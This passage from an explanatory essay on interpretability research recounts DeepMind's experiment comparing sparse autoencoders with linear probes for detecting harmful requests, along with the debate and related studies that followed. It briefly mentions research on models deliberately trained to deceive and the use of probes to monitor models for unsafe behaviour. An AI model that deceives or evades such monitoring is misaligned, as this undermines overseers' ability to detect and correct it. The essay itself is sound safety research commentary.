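| Several latents | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | About 0.002 lower than on the originals | 0.04 to 0.05 lower than on the originals |

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the gap for probes with several latents. In their summary, they call the performance on unfamiliar requests "distinctly worse", but in their detailed results they describe a generally small gap once a probe uses at least five latents.

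The linear probe did so well that the autoencoders had almost no room to beat it. The test still had some value, because the team would have counted a close result as a success if the method worked in a different way. But the autoencoders would have had a better chance to show an advantage on a task where linear probes struggle.

### Why the team changed course

The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but they still expected the method to help people investigate mysterious behaviour in models. They said they might return to it if someone made progress on its main flaws.

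The team did not consider its own experiment a sufficient reason. Other groups had found similar failures when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information. The few successes with good comparisons were mostly on narrow tasks. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

Marks objected that sparse probing does not test whether an autoencoder has found the right concepts. Even an autoencoder that had found them might not help a sparse probe on unfamiliar requests, he argued, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. He thought the experiment was more a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about harmful intent, so a tool justified by its usefulness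 should be able to detect it.

Marks is right that the sparse probes' results could reflect either a bad dictionary or a complicated concept, and Smith and colleagues had listed both as possible explanations. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe on the rebuilt activations. That probe still did worse on unfamiliar requests even though it could use everything the autoencoder preserved, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

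### Other results from 2025 and 2026

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, reports a wider comparison across many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, write that promising results repeatedly misled them at first. The advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

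A 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoids the problem of not knowing the true features by using artificial data whose features are known. Three of the four leading designs it tested found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This is more direct evidence about the doubtful part than the DeepMind experiment, and it suggests that good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether a design had found the true features. Features in a real network may be easier or harder to find than the artificial ones.

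There is also evidence in the method's favour. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seemed to the DeepMind team to substantially reduce some known flaws. Marks and his co-authors had used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any labelled examples that separated gender from the property they wanted it to learn. Few other methods can attempt this. Marks later became less confident that the approach would work on harder cases, because deleting gendered words also did well on that task.

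Some of the disagreement comes from different hopes. Marks had never expected a complete list of concepts. He thought that if interpretability was going to be useful, vague and approximate versions should already be useful. He accepted that people who had counted on enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

### Whether the test could have come sooner

The papers that made sparse autoencoders popular appeared in 2023. The first broad comparison with strong alternatives, "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?", appeared in February 2025, after fourteen to twenty-six months of work. Nobody has published a total for the people or money involved, but Smith and colleagues say that they and much of their field had put a lot of energy into the method.

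Researchers had tried it on practical tasks before then. Kantamneni and colleagues list three such studies from 2024, including one that used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, the coded patterns programmers use to search text. But each study examined a single example, and the quality of the comparisons varied. Few people had published negative results.

If the small autoencoders of 2023 had failed, people could reasonably have answered that larger ones would work. DeepMind therefore had to train its large collection, Gemma Scope, before it could run this experiment fairly. But it could have run the experiment as soon as the collection was ready, and one part, training a linear probe, needed no autoencoder and little compute. The team would have learned early on from the probe's near-perfect score that the method had strong competition.

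Some of the by-products were still useful. While comparing its harmful and harmless examples, the team noticed that one of the most informative latents seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which probably helped the linear probes too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar problems by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. The by-product with the clearest practical use was the idea that linear probes might monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute, and it did not depend on autoencoders.

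The DeepMind test would not have satisfied Soares. He supports interpretability research, but thinks it will solve the hard problem only if the tools still work on a system whose abilities have leapt far beyond its training, and if people can then use them to redirect that system. Detecting harmful requests to a small chat model is much easier, so a method that fails at it is unlikely to manage the harder task. That makes the test a useful early check, although passing it would have been weak evidence that a method could do what Soares requires.

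The team's experience also supports the view that researchers often misidentify the hard part. Running the experiment led Smith and colleagues to doubt that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar requests, and an earlier test might have rested on the same assumption.

A single case can't show how often late testing wastes effort, especially one remembered for its bad result. If the autoencoders had performed better, few people would now describe the test as late. The opposite mistake, dropping a good idea after an early test, is harder to see because there may never be a later success to show that the test was wrong. A fair estimate would need a list of agendas, compiled before anyone knew their outcomes, and a record of when each team ran its first serious test.
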